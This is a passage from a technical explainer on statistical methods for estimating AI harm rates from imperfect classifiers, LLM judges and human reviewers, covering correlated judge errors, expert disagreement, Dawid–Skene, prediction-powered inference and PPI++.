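Reviewing only flagged answers also reduces the effect of reviewer errors. In the rare-harm example, where the true rate is 0.1%, these reviewers would call 1.09% of a random sample harmful, nearly all of it by mistake. If they read only the 1,899 answers the classifier flagged, they would confirm about 820. This implies a rate of 0.082%, close to the 0.090% of all answers that were both harmful and flagged. Their false positives matter much less because the flagged set contains only 999 harmless answers, compared with 999,000 in the full set. The advantage shrinks if the flagged harmless answers are borderline, since reviewers will misjudge more of them.

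### Mistakes and contested definitions

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge whether model responses in mental-health conversations were desirable, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong. If every response has a correct label, and clinicians err independently and equally often on good and bad responses, this agreement implies that each clinician is wrong about 13% to 18% of the time.

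With an error rate of 15%, J is 0.7. If undesired responses fell from 40% to 20%, the clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 29%, a reduction of a third instead of a half. The clinicians actually found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If their disagreements were random mistakes that affected both models equally, the true improvement was larger.

These were deliberately difficult conversations, so agreement on ordinary ones may be higher. The figures also measure how well clinicians agree on the quality of responses, not on whether a user's message indicates psychosis or mania, which is the judgement behind OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show such signs.

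Calculating an error rate from disagreement assumes that each item has a right answer. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. After a 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Ratings differed more for responses about suicide than for those about attention disorders.

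Reliability was lowest for ratings of how clearly a response set out the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a score of 2, and explained in an interview that a good score required the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Another gave scores from 3 to 5 because she or he thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help without claiming to offer therapy. If a developer counted scores below 3 as violations, the same 360 responses would have a violation rate of at least 92% by the first psychiatrist's labels and zero by the second's.

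More reviewers would average out random slips but would not settle this disagreement. The average of the two experts' scores reflects a standard that neither of them holds. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend methods that preserve expert disagreement rather than average it away. For a harm rate, that could mean publishing one figure for each defensible definition of harm. Once a written policy fixes the definition, labels that depart from it are mistakes, and an error model makes sense again.

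Experts can agree much better than this. Two studies concern VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians gave the same rating only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on what they were rating. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and language-model judges agreed with the clinicians about as well. Some of the earlier disagreement may therefore have come from the materials or instructions. But when clinicians in the later study disagreed, the most common split, in 27.5% of cases, was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm".

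Training doesn't always resolve such differences. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tests chatbots in conversations with simulated teenagers. Its clinicians had two sessions to align their ratings but still concluded that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective.

### Pooling several classifiers

Developers who can't get reliable human labels sometimes take a majority vote of several classifiers. If three classifiers each have a false positive rate of 5% and err independently, at least two of them wrongly flag the same harmless answer with probability

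3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

If the classifiers all err on the same answers, the false positive rate of their majority vote stays at 5%, and adding a hundred more classifiers of the same kind would not lower it.

Real classifiers fall in between. Suppose 2% of harmless answers mislead all three, perhaps because they are fiction about violence, and independent errors bring each classifier's false positive rate to 5%. The majority then wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers. Adding more classifiers could bring this down to 2% but no further, and 2% is still far too high for measuring a harm that occurs in one answer in a thousand.

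In the toxicity labels analysed by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, the errors of three older models were not independent. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 had false positive rates of 13% to 15%. With independent errors, a majority vote would have wrongly flagged 5.3% of the non-toxic texts, but it flagged 10.6%. All three models were wrong on 4.3% of the non-toxic texts, about 16 times the share expected if their errors were independent.

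Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

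For a yes-or-no label, what matters is how often classifiers fail on the same cases, which isn't quite the same as how often they choose the same wrong option. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared failures by recording which items each of nine models from seven families got wrong and correlating those records. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, about the same as in the example where 2% of answers mislead every classifier.

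A standard formula converts this correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For k = 9 judges this gives 2.2, and adding similar judges could not raise it above 1/ρ, about 2.6. The majority was right on 72% of items, but would have been right on about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

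More recent models seem to share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on a general benchmark and 0.60 on pairs from a safety dataset, so the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. On the safety pairs, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge (71%). The errors in ten judgements from five small open models had a correlation of only 0.21, but the ten judgements were still worth only about 3.5 independent ones, and they were much less accurate on the general benchmark.

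Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak models, because the two groups made different mistakes. Mixing them raised the accuracy of the majority vote on the safety pairs to 71%. On the general benchmark, however, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

Wrong reference labels could explain some of these correlations. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. If 5% of the benchmark's labels were wrong and the three strong judges otherwise erred independently, their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.56, which matches the observed value. To explain the correlation on the safety pairs, about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong, or at least debatable. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the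 reference labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on the small models, whose many real errors would hide the effect. Some of Kohli's labels may also be wrong, since a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions, shared training data and shared misconceptions among the possible reasons GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answers. Whatever the cause, a panel's agreement is weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests, and comparing the panel with imperfect labels can't show how much weaker.

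Shared error is most extreme when the same grader labels both the forecast and the real traffic, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation. Agreement between the two flagged rates then doesn't show that either is accurate. If both are 0.19%, both true rates could be 0.1%, as in the rare-harm example, or both could be zero if the grader's false positive rate is 0.19%.

### Estimating error rates without a reference

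Statisticians have developed ways to estimate error rates when nobody knows the true labels. These methods replace a trusted reference with assumptions about how the errors of different labels are related.

Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed the best-known method for estimating observers' error rates when the true labels are unknown, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They developed it for errors in patient records. The method starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and calculates each observer's error rates against that guess. It then uses those error rates to estimate the probability that each case is positive, giving more weight to more reliable observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

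Researchers can estimate the true rate and each classifier's error rates from how the classifiers' labels agree, provided their errors are independent given the true label. The labels are then correlated only because they all track the truth. The covariance between two labels is J₁J₂θ(1 − θ), where θ is the true rate and J is a classifier's sensitivity minus its false positive rate, so classifiers that agree more with the others must have a higher J. Three classifiers can produce eight patterns of yes and no. The frequencies must add up to 100%, which leaves seven independent numbers, exactly enough to estimate seven unknowns: the true rate, three sensitivities and three false positive rates. Researchers also have to assume that the classifiers are better than chance, because swapping "harmful" and "harmless" throughout would fit the data equally well.

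The method fails when classifiers share errors. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and three classifiers catch every harmful answer but wrongly flag the same 5% of harmless ones. Their labels always agree, so the method estimates that all three are perfectly accurate and that 5.95% of answers are harmful. In Kohli's tests, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panels lost through correlated errors.

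Hui and Walter need only two tests, but they apply both to two populations in which the condition is not equally common. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, which gives six frequencies for estimating six unknowns. The unknowns are the true rate in each population and each test's sensitivity and false positive rate. The method assumes that the tests err independently given the truth, and that each test has the same error rates in both populations.

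Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. A separate study of 362 patients with confirmed tuberculosis had found similar miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%. Since all 362 were ill, their results can't be used to check the false positive rates. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of theirs were skin tests. If some healthy children reacted to both, the method would have counted them as infected.

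A developer could use ordinary traffic and a difficult test set as the two populations, since harm is much more common in the test set. But the harmful answers in the test set are also likely to differ in kind, so each classifier's sensitivity would probably differ between the two populations. The method uses all six frequencies to estimate the six unknowns, which leaves no data to test either assumption.

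*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) relaxes the independence assumption. Its method needs at least three imperfect labels for each text, with errors that are independent given the truth, the other variables in the analysis and the recorded features of the text. For example, classifiers might often mistake fiction for real threats. If the features identify fiction, the method can estimate separate error rates for it, and the shared difficulty no longer causes bias. The assumption still fails if the classifiers tend to wrongly flag the same stories.

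With three labels, researchers again have seven frequencies for seven unknowns at each combination of features, so they can't test the assumption that the labels' errors are independent. With four labels they have 15 frequencies and nine unknowns, and the six extra frequencies let them test it. Passing the test doesn't prove independence, because if every classifier flagged the same harmless answers, the labels would pass however many there were.

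In simulations where the independence assumption held, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, compared with 2% for intervals based on a majority vote of the same three labels. Egami and Shin also used the method on 1,412 online complaints in China to test whether accusations against prefecture officials were less likely to reach higher authorities. GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4 labelled the accusations. The method's intervals contained the estimate from expert labels in 86% of resamples, compared with 15% to 57% for intervals based on one model's uncorrected labels. The shortfall from 95% may reflect errors that the three models still shared. Adding 500 expert labels and dropping the independence assumption raised the method's figure from 86% to 98%.

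Egami and Shin advise treating related models as one group and finding at least three groups whose errors have different causes. Human coders could form one group, even if they are less accurate than the models.

If researchers make no assumption about independence, a panel's labels alone reveal nothing about the true rate. Chen and colleagues prove that any rate from 0% to 100% could produce the observed labels, because the labels could be unrelated to the truth. Limits on the error rates from outside evidence restore some information. If a classifier's sensitivity is at least q_min and its false positive rate at most f_max, then

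(p − f_max) / (1 − f_max) ≤ θ ≤ p / q_min

In the rare-harm example, a sensitivity of at least 80% and a false positive rate of at most 0.15% would place the true rate between 0.04% and 0.24%. This range holds even if every classifier in a panel makes the same mistakes, but researchers need trustworthy reference labels to set those limits. In the toxicity data, limits estimated from labelled texts put the toxic share between 47% and 74%, a range that included the true share of 65%. GPT-4's labels alone gave this range, and adding the limits for the other two models didn't narrow it.

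### From messages to users

Errors can also recur within one person's messages. The earlier estimate of wrongly counted users assumed independent errors. With one false flag per 100,000 harmless messages and 100 messages per user, about 0.1% of unaffected users would be wrongly counted. If each wrongly flagged user instead receives ten false flags, perhaps because they are writing a novel about psychosis, only 0.01% are wrongly counted at the same false positive rate per message.

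For missed cases, by contrast, shared errors reduce the proportion of users a classifier catches. A classifier that catches half of all messages showing signs of a crisis will catch at least one of five such messages from a user 97% of the time if its misses are independent. If it instead misses every message from the half of affected users who express themselves indirectly, it will catch only 50% of users, however many messages they send.

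OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania, 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, suggest that flags cluster among a small group of users. If one flagged message is enough to count a user and users send an average of 100 messages a week, flags scattered at random would reach about 1% of users, 14 times the reported share. At the reported share, each counted user would have an average of about 14 flagged messages. Such clusters would arise from people in a real crisis, or from a classifier that repeatedly mislabels the same novelist's messages, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell which.

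Researchers also can't correct a rate per user with precision measured on messages, because the same precision is compatible with very different shares of users. Suppose 100 users in crisis have ten flagged messages each, and another 1,000 messages are flagged falsely. Half of the flagged messages are then genuine. If each false flag belongs to a different user who isn't in crisis, only 100 of the 1,100 flagged users, or 9%, are in crisis. If those users have ten false flags each, 100 of the 200 flagged users, or half, are in crisis. To correct the rate per user, researchers need to sample flagged users and have reviewers judge each user's messages together.

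## Combining automated labels with a hand-labelled sample

The Rogan–Gladen correction works only if the classifier's error rates are the same in the validation sample as in the data being measured. Researchers can drop that assumption if they hand-label a random sample of that data. They can then use the sample to estimate how far wrong labels push the rate up or down, whatever mistakes the classifier makes.

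### Adding back the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. For a harm rate it has three steps:

1. The classifier labels all the cases, which gives the flagged rate.
2. Reviewers label a random sample of cases from the same population. For each one, the researchers subtract the hard label from the reference label. The difference is 1 for a missed case, −1 for a false positive and 0 for a correct label.
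3. The researchers add the average difference to the flagged rate.

In the rare-harm example, the classifier flags 0.19% of a million answers, but only 0.1% are harmful. A random sample of 100,000 answers would contain about 10 misses and 100 false positives, so hand labelling would find about 90 fewer harmful answers than the classifier flags, a difference of −0.09 percentage points. Adding this to 0.19% gives the true rate of 0.1%.

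The estimate is unbiased because the flagged rate averages p, the difference between the labels averages θ − p, and the two add up to θ. This holds for any sensitivity and false positive rate, even if the classifier makes most of its mistakes on long answers, favours models from its own family, or does worse than chance. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

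The method still requires the hand-labelled sample to come from the population being measured. On the difficult test set, 70% of answers are harmful and the same classifier flags 63%, so the average difference is about +7 points. Adding that difference to the flagged rate in live traffic would give a harm rate of about 7.2% instead of 0.1%. The reference labels must also be right, because the method reproduces the reviewers' mistakes, as the Rogan–Gladen correction does.

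A third, easily overlooked requirement is that the classifier be independent of the hand-labelled data, as Angelopoulos and colleagues assume. If developers rewrite a grader's instructions until it agrees with a set of hand labels, the grader will make fewer mistakes on that set than on other data, and the correction will be too small.

### Weighting the automated labels

An unbiased estimate can still be less precise than hand labels alone. If the classifier labels n cases and reviewers label m others, the variance of the estimate is

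p(1 − p)/n + v/m

where v is the variance of the difference between the two labels. For a rare harm, v is almost equal to the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong. The variance from hand labels alone is θ(1 − θ)/m, which for a rare harm is almost θ/m. Automated labels therefore help only if the classifier makes fewer mistakes than there are harmful cases.

The classifier in the rare-harm example fails this test. It mislabels 1,099 answers in a million, and only 1,000 are harmful. Even with unlimited automated labels, the combined estimate has 10% higher variance than an estimate from the hand labels alone. A program that never flagged anything would do better, because it would make 1,000 mistakes and leave the hand-labelled estimate unchanged.

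Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the automated labels a weight, λ:

estimate = harmful share of the sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample)

A weight of 0 leaves the classifier out, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight because the two flagged rates are equal on average.

Suppose a sample of 100,000 answers contains 110 harmful answers and 210 flagged ones, while the overall flagged rate predicts 190 flagged answers. The 20 extra flags suggest that the sample has more harm than the traffic as a whole. The original method subtracts all 20 from the 110 harmful answers, which gives an estimated harm rate of 0.090%. But only 47% of flagged answers are harmful, so the 20 extra flags account for about 9.5 extra harmful answers. Subtracting 9.5 instead gives 0.1005%.

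The best weight is the covariance of the two labels divided by (1 + m/n) times the variance of the hard label. When automated labels are plentiful, m/n is close to zero and the weight becomes

Jθ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)] = κ

κ is also the attenuation factor for a label used as an explanatory variable. In both cases, κ is the amount of harm that an extra flag predicts, because it measures how much more often flagged cases are harmful than unflagged ones.

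With this weight, the variance is lower than with hand labels alone by the fraction J × κ, the squared correlation between the hard label and the truth. In the example, J × κ is 0.899 × 0.474 = 0.43, so the variance falls by 43%. The table compares the methods when reviewers label a random 100,000 answers and the classifier labels a million:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
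| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.0126 |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | 0.0113 |
| Hand labels alone | 0.0100 |
| PPI++ | 0.0078 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. A classifier identified spiral galaxies in 1.36 million telescope images so accurately that weighting made almost no difference, and the weighted and unweighted methods were both far more precise than hand labels alone. Another dataset had only 1,596 observations of deforestation in the Amazon. Once reviewers had labelled a large share of these observations, the unweighted method did worse than hand labels alone because few automated labels were left to add information. The weighted method did better than both the unweighted method and hand labels alone.

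The gain means a study needs fewer hand labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for the number needed to detect an effect, and warns that researchers who plan a study as if predictions were true labels will collect too few. In the rare-harm example, detecting a halving of harm between two models with the usual 80% chance would take about 47,000 hand-labelled answers from each model, or about 29,000 with PPI++ and plentiful automated labels.

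These results apply to large samples, and for rare harms a sample of 1,000 isn't large. There is a 37% chance that it contains no harmful answers. If it contains none, the estimated covariance is zero, so the estimated weight is zero, and PPI++ gives a harm rate of 0% with a confidence interval of zero width. The number of harmful answers in the sample is a better guide than the sample size to whether the interval can be trusted.

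### The comparison with Rogan–Gladen

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that part of the ranking in the table holds generally. Even unweighted prediction-powered inference has a variance no larger than Rogan–Gladen's when both use the same random hand-labelled sample. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise in large samples as any standard estimator using the same labels. It matches the precision of a maximum likelihood estimate that fits the true rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate together.

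Rogan–Gladen does worse because it takes only the two error rates from the hand-labelled sample and ignores how many of the sampled cases were positive. Dividing by J then magnifies the noise.

The paper tested the methods on simulated sets of 2,000 cases with true rates from 10% to 90%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity were each between 60% and 80%, and reviewers labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the cases. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from the unweighted method. When both were 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

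The second test used people's votes on Chatbot Arena, where "positive" means that the voter preferred Claude Opus 4 to a rival model. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and the researchers treated a random tenth of the 414 to 494 votes per comparison as hand labels. Over 1,000 repetitions, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Width (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 |
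| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 76 to 96 |

Intervals from the judges' raw verdicts were unreliable, and for some pairs of models they never contained the true win rate.

The paper omits the obvious alternative of using the 41 to 49 hand labels alone. For these labels, the textbook formula gives an interval 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the reported PPI++ intervals. The judges could add little information because their J was only 0.14 to 0.46. When about half the cases are positive, κ is close to J, so using the judges can reduce the variance by at most about J², or 2% to 21%. PPI++ was clearly the best of the corrections tested, but the results don't show that the judges were worth using.

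*AutoEval Done Right* applies prediction-powered inference to a wider range of evaluations, including ranking computer vision models and testing systems that predict how well proteins function.

### Fresh labels or reused error rates

The plain-language summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* calls the approach based on hand-labelled samples "often, though not always" more reliable for the same labelling budget. The budget depends on how many models a developer wants to measure, because prediction-powered inference needs a new random sample for each model and period, while a Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse its error rates.

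In the rare-harm example, suppose the developer wants a standard error of 0.01 percentage points and has unlimited automated labels. PPI++ needs about 57,000 hand-labelled answers for each model. Rogan–Gladen needs about 140,000, nearly all of them harmless, but the developer can reuse them across models. Rogan–Gladen therefore needs fewer hand-labelled answers in total once there are three or more models.

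That saving depends on stable error rates. If the false positive rate rises, an estimate that reuses an old correction can fail to show that harm has halved. A fresh hand-labelled sample would include the additional false positives, so the new correction would account for them.

Fresh samples are easier to justify when one sample can correct several rates. Reviewers who check each answer for 20 kinds of harm can correct 20 rates with the same 57,000 answers, although each answer takes longer to review.

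### Labels as outcomes in a regression

The same principle extends to regressions in which the label is the outcome, such as a study of which models or users are associated with more harm. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version design-based supervised learning. It replaces each automated label with a corrected value:

- A case without a hand label keeps the classifier's prediction.
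- A hand-labelled case gets the prediction plus (reference label − prediction) / sampling probability.

Suppose reviewers label a random 1% of cases. A false positive in their sample gets the value 1 + (0 − 1)/0.01 = −99. That value makes no sense for a single case, but the case represents 100 similar false positives, and the other 99 keep the value 1. The 100 values average zero, which is the correct value. The researchers then run an ordinary regression on the corrected values.

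The correction works at every value of the explanatory variables, so it allows the classifier's errors to differ between the groups in the regression. If the classifier makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, the estimated difference between the models is still right in large samples. Egami and colleagues also let a separate statistical model improve the predictions by combining the classifier's hard label with other information about the text. To keep the predictions independent of the hand labels used to correct them, they split the data into parts and predict each part using a model trained on the others.

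The sampling probabilities can differ between cases as long as each is known and above zero, so reviewers can concentrate on the most informative cases. In the rare-harm example, they could read all 1,899 flagged answers and a random 18,000 of the unflagged ones. These roughly 20,000 labels would give a standard error of about 0.008 points, the same as 100,000 random labels with PPI++. Reading only the flagged answers would violate the rule, because unflagged harmful answers would have no chance of being sampled.

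However, the 18,000 unflagged answers would contain only about two missed cases, and each would count as 55 in the estimate. Reviewers would have a 16% chance of finding none, in which case the estimate would include only the harm that the classifier caught. An ordinary confidence interval is unreliable with so few cases.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 bills from the US Congress. GPT-3 labelled whether each bill concerned the economy, and the regression related the bill's topic to its sponsor's party, ideology and chamber. Confidence intervals from GPT-3's uncorrected labels contained the true coefficients far too rarely, while those from the method and from hand labels alone did so about as often as intended. In the version with equal numbers of economic and other bills, the method's typical error was 14% smaller than that of hand labels alone. The improvement rose to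 31% when the researchers gave GPT-3 five examples.

They also estimated how common various categories were in 17 collections of text, using 100 hand labels each time and the language model Flan-UL2 as the classifier. For misinformation, the model was 78% accurate. The raw rate was off by 9 percentage points, and its 95% interval contained the true rate in only 0.6% of trials. The corrected interval contained it in 96% of trials, and the corrected estimate had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for hand labels alone. For toxicity, the model was only 57% accurate and the raw rate was off by 35 points. The correction removed this bias, but its typical error of 4.9 points was hardly better than the 5.0 from hand labels alone.

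This method therefore corrects for a poor classifier's errors, but such a classifier doesn't save much hand-labelling. The method also requires all the texts to be available when sampling begins, so it can't use this month's hand labels to correct estimates from next month's traffic.

### Labels as explanatory variables

Researchers who study what follows a harmful conversation often have hand labels from a separate validation set that doesn't record the outcome. The methods above can't use such a set because they need hand labels and outcomes for the same cases. Battaglia and colleagues developed their bias correction for this situation.

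Their warning about intervals that have the right width but are centred on the wrong value applies strongly to the rare-harm example. The difference in return rates between the 1,899 flagged conversations and the rest has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 95% interval around the measured 9.5 points runs from about 7 to 12. The true difference is 20 points. A larger dataset would narrow the interval but leave it centred around 9.5.

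To show when this matters, Battaglia and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of false positives among all cases by the square root of the number of cases. The larger the result, the more label errors matter relative to sampling error. (They call this share the "false-positive rate", but it is a share of all cases and not of the true negatives.)

Other corrections for explanatory variables need a validation sample comparable in size to the full dataset. This one needs a sample that is large only relative to the square root of the number of cases, which is 1,000 for a million conversations. But in the rare-harm example, even 5,000 validated conversations would contain only about five false positives, too few to estimate the share well.

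Christensen and colleagues asked whether the bootstrap could do the same job. The bootstrap measures an estimate's error by simulating many datasets that resemble the real one, repeating the analysis on each, and comparing the results with the value used in the simulation. The usual version resamples the recorded data and treats the labels as correct, so its simulations contain no label errors and can't reveal the bias that such errors cause.

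Christensen and colleagues show that one natural correction, treating the classifier's labels as the truth and corrupting them again at the known error rates, generally gives the wrong bias when the true label is related to the other variables in the regression. Their own version draws a true label and an automated label together for each case, so that the errors occur at the right rates regardless of the other variables. They also adjust for uncertainty about the error rates and, separately, for datasets in which one of the two label values is rare.

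They tested these versions on simulated datasets of 8,000 to 32,000 cases, of which 707 to 1,414 were validated. When half the cases were positive, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect at most 16% of the time. The simple repair raised this to 53–73%, and the new version with both adjustments raised it to 93–95%. When only 5% of cases were positive, the new version's intervals contained the true effect 79–94% of the time. It did worst in the smallest dataset when a third of the flags were false. In the rare-harm example more than half the flags are false, so the method may well fail there.

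In an application to wages, correcting for a small share of labelling errors changed the estimate considerably. A language-model classifier labelled 2.4% of 16,315 advertisements for hotel and restaurant jobs in San Diego as offering remote work. An estimated 0.9% of all the advertisements were false positives, and the researchers assumed that the same share were false negatives. Without correction, the estimated pay premium for remote work was 0.65 log points. The bootstrap raised it to 0.90 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.06), and the correction by Battaglia and colleagues gave almost the same estimate.

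False positives make up more than a third of the flags here, too many for the approximation behind both corrections to be accurate. The error shares imply a κ of about 0.62, and dividing 0.65 by 0.62 gives a premium of about 1.05, near the upper end of the interval. The 0.9% also comes from about nine false positives among 1,000 validated advertisements, so no version of the correction can be very precise.

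All of these corrections assume that the label errors are unrelated to whatever else affects the outcome, which was not true of Farahat's job postings. Researchers need hand labels and outcomes for the same cases to check this assumption.

### Bounds when the error rates are uncertain

Sometimes nobody can label a fresh sample, and researchers know the error rates only within limits. They might have found false positive rates between 0.05% and 0.15% on earlier models and expect the next model's rate to fall in the same range. They can then report a range for the true rate instead of a single corrected figure.

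The Rogan–Gladen estimate (p − f)/(q − f) falls when either f or q rises, as long as the flagged rate is below the sensitivity. The two ends of the range are therefore

(p − f_max) / (q_max − f_max) and (p − f_min) / (q_min − f_min)

With a flagged rate of 0.19% and a sensitivity of 90%, the true rate is between 0.04% (if the false positive rate is 0.15%) and 0.16% (if it is 0.05%). If the sensitivity could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, the range would grow only to between 0.04% and 0.18%. With the sensitivity at 90% and a million answers, sampling error in the flagged rate widens the range slightly, to between about 0.03% and 0.17%.

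Bounds are also useful for comparing models, but the result depends on whether their false positive rates can differ. Suppose the flagged rate falls from 0.190% to 0.145% with a new model. If each model's false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, the new model's true rate is between 0% and 0.11%. This overlaps with the old model's range of 0.04% to 0.16%, so harm may have fallen, stayed the same or risen.

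If the false positive rate is unknown but the same for both models, the true rate must have fallen by about 0.05 percentage points, but the percentage reduction remains uncertain. The reduction is 32% at a false positive rate of 0.05%, 50% at 0.10%, and close to 100% just below 0.145%, the highest value that the new model's flagged rate allows.
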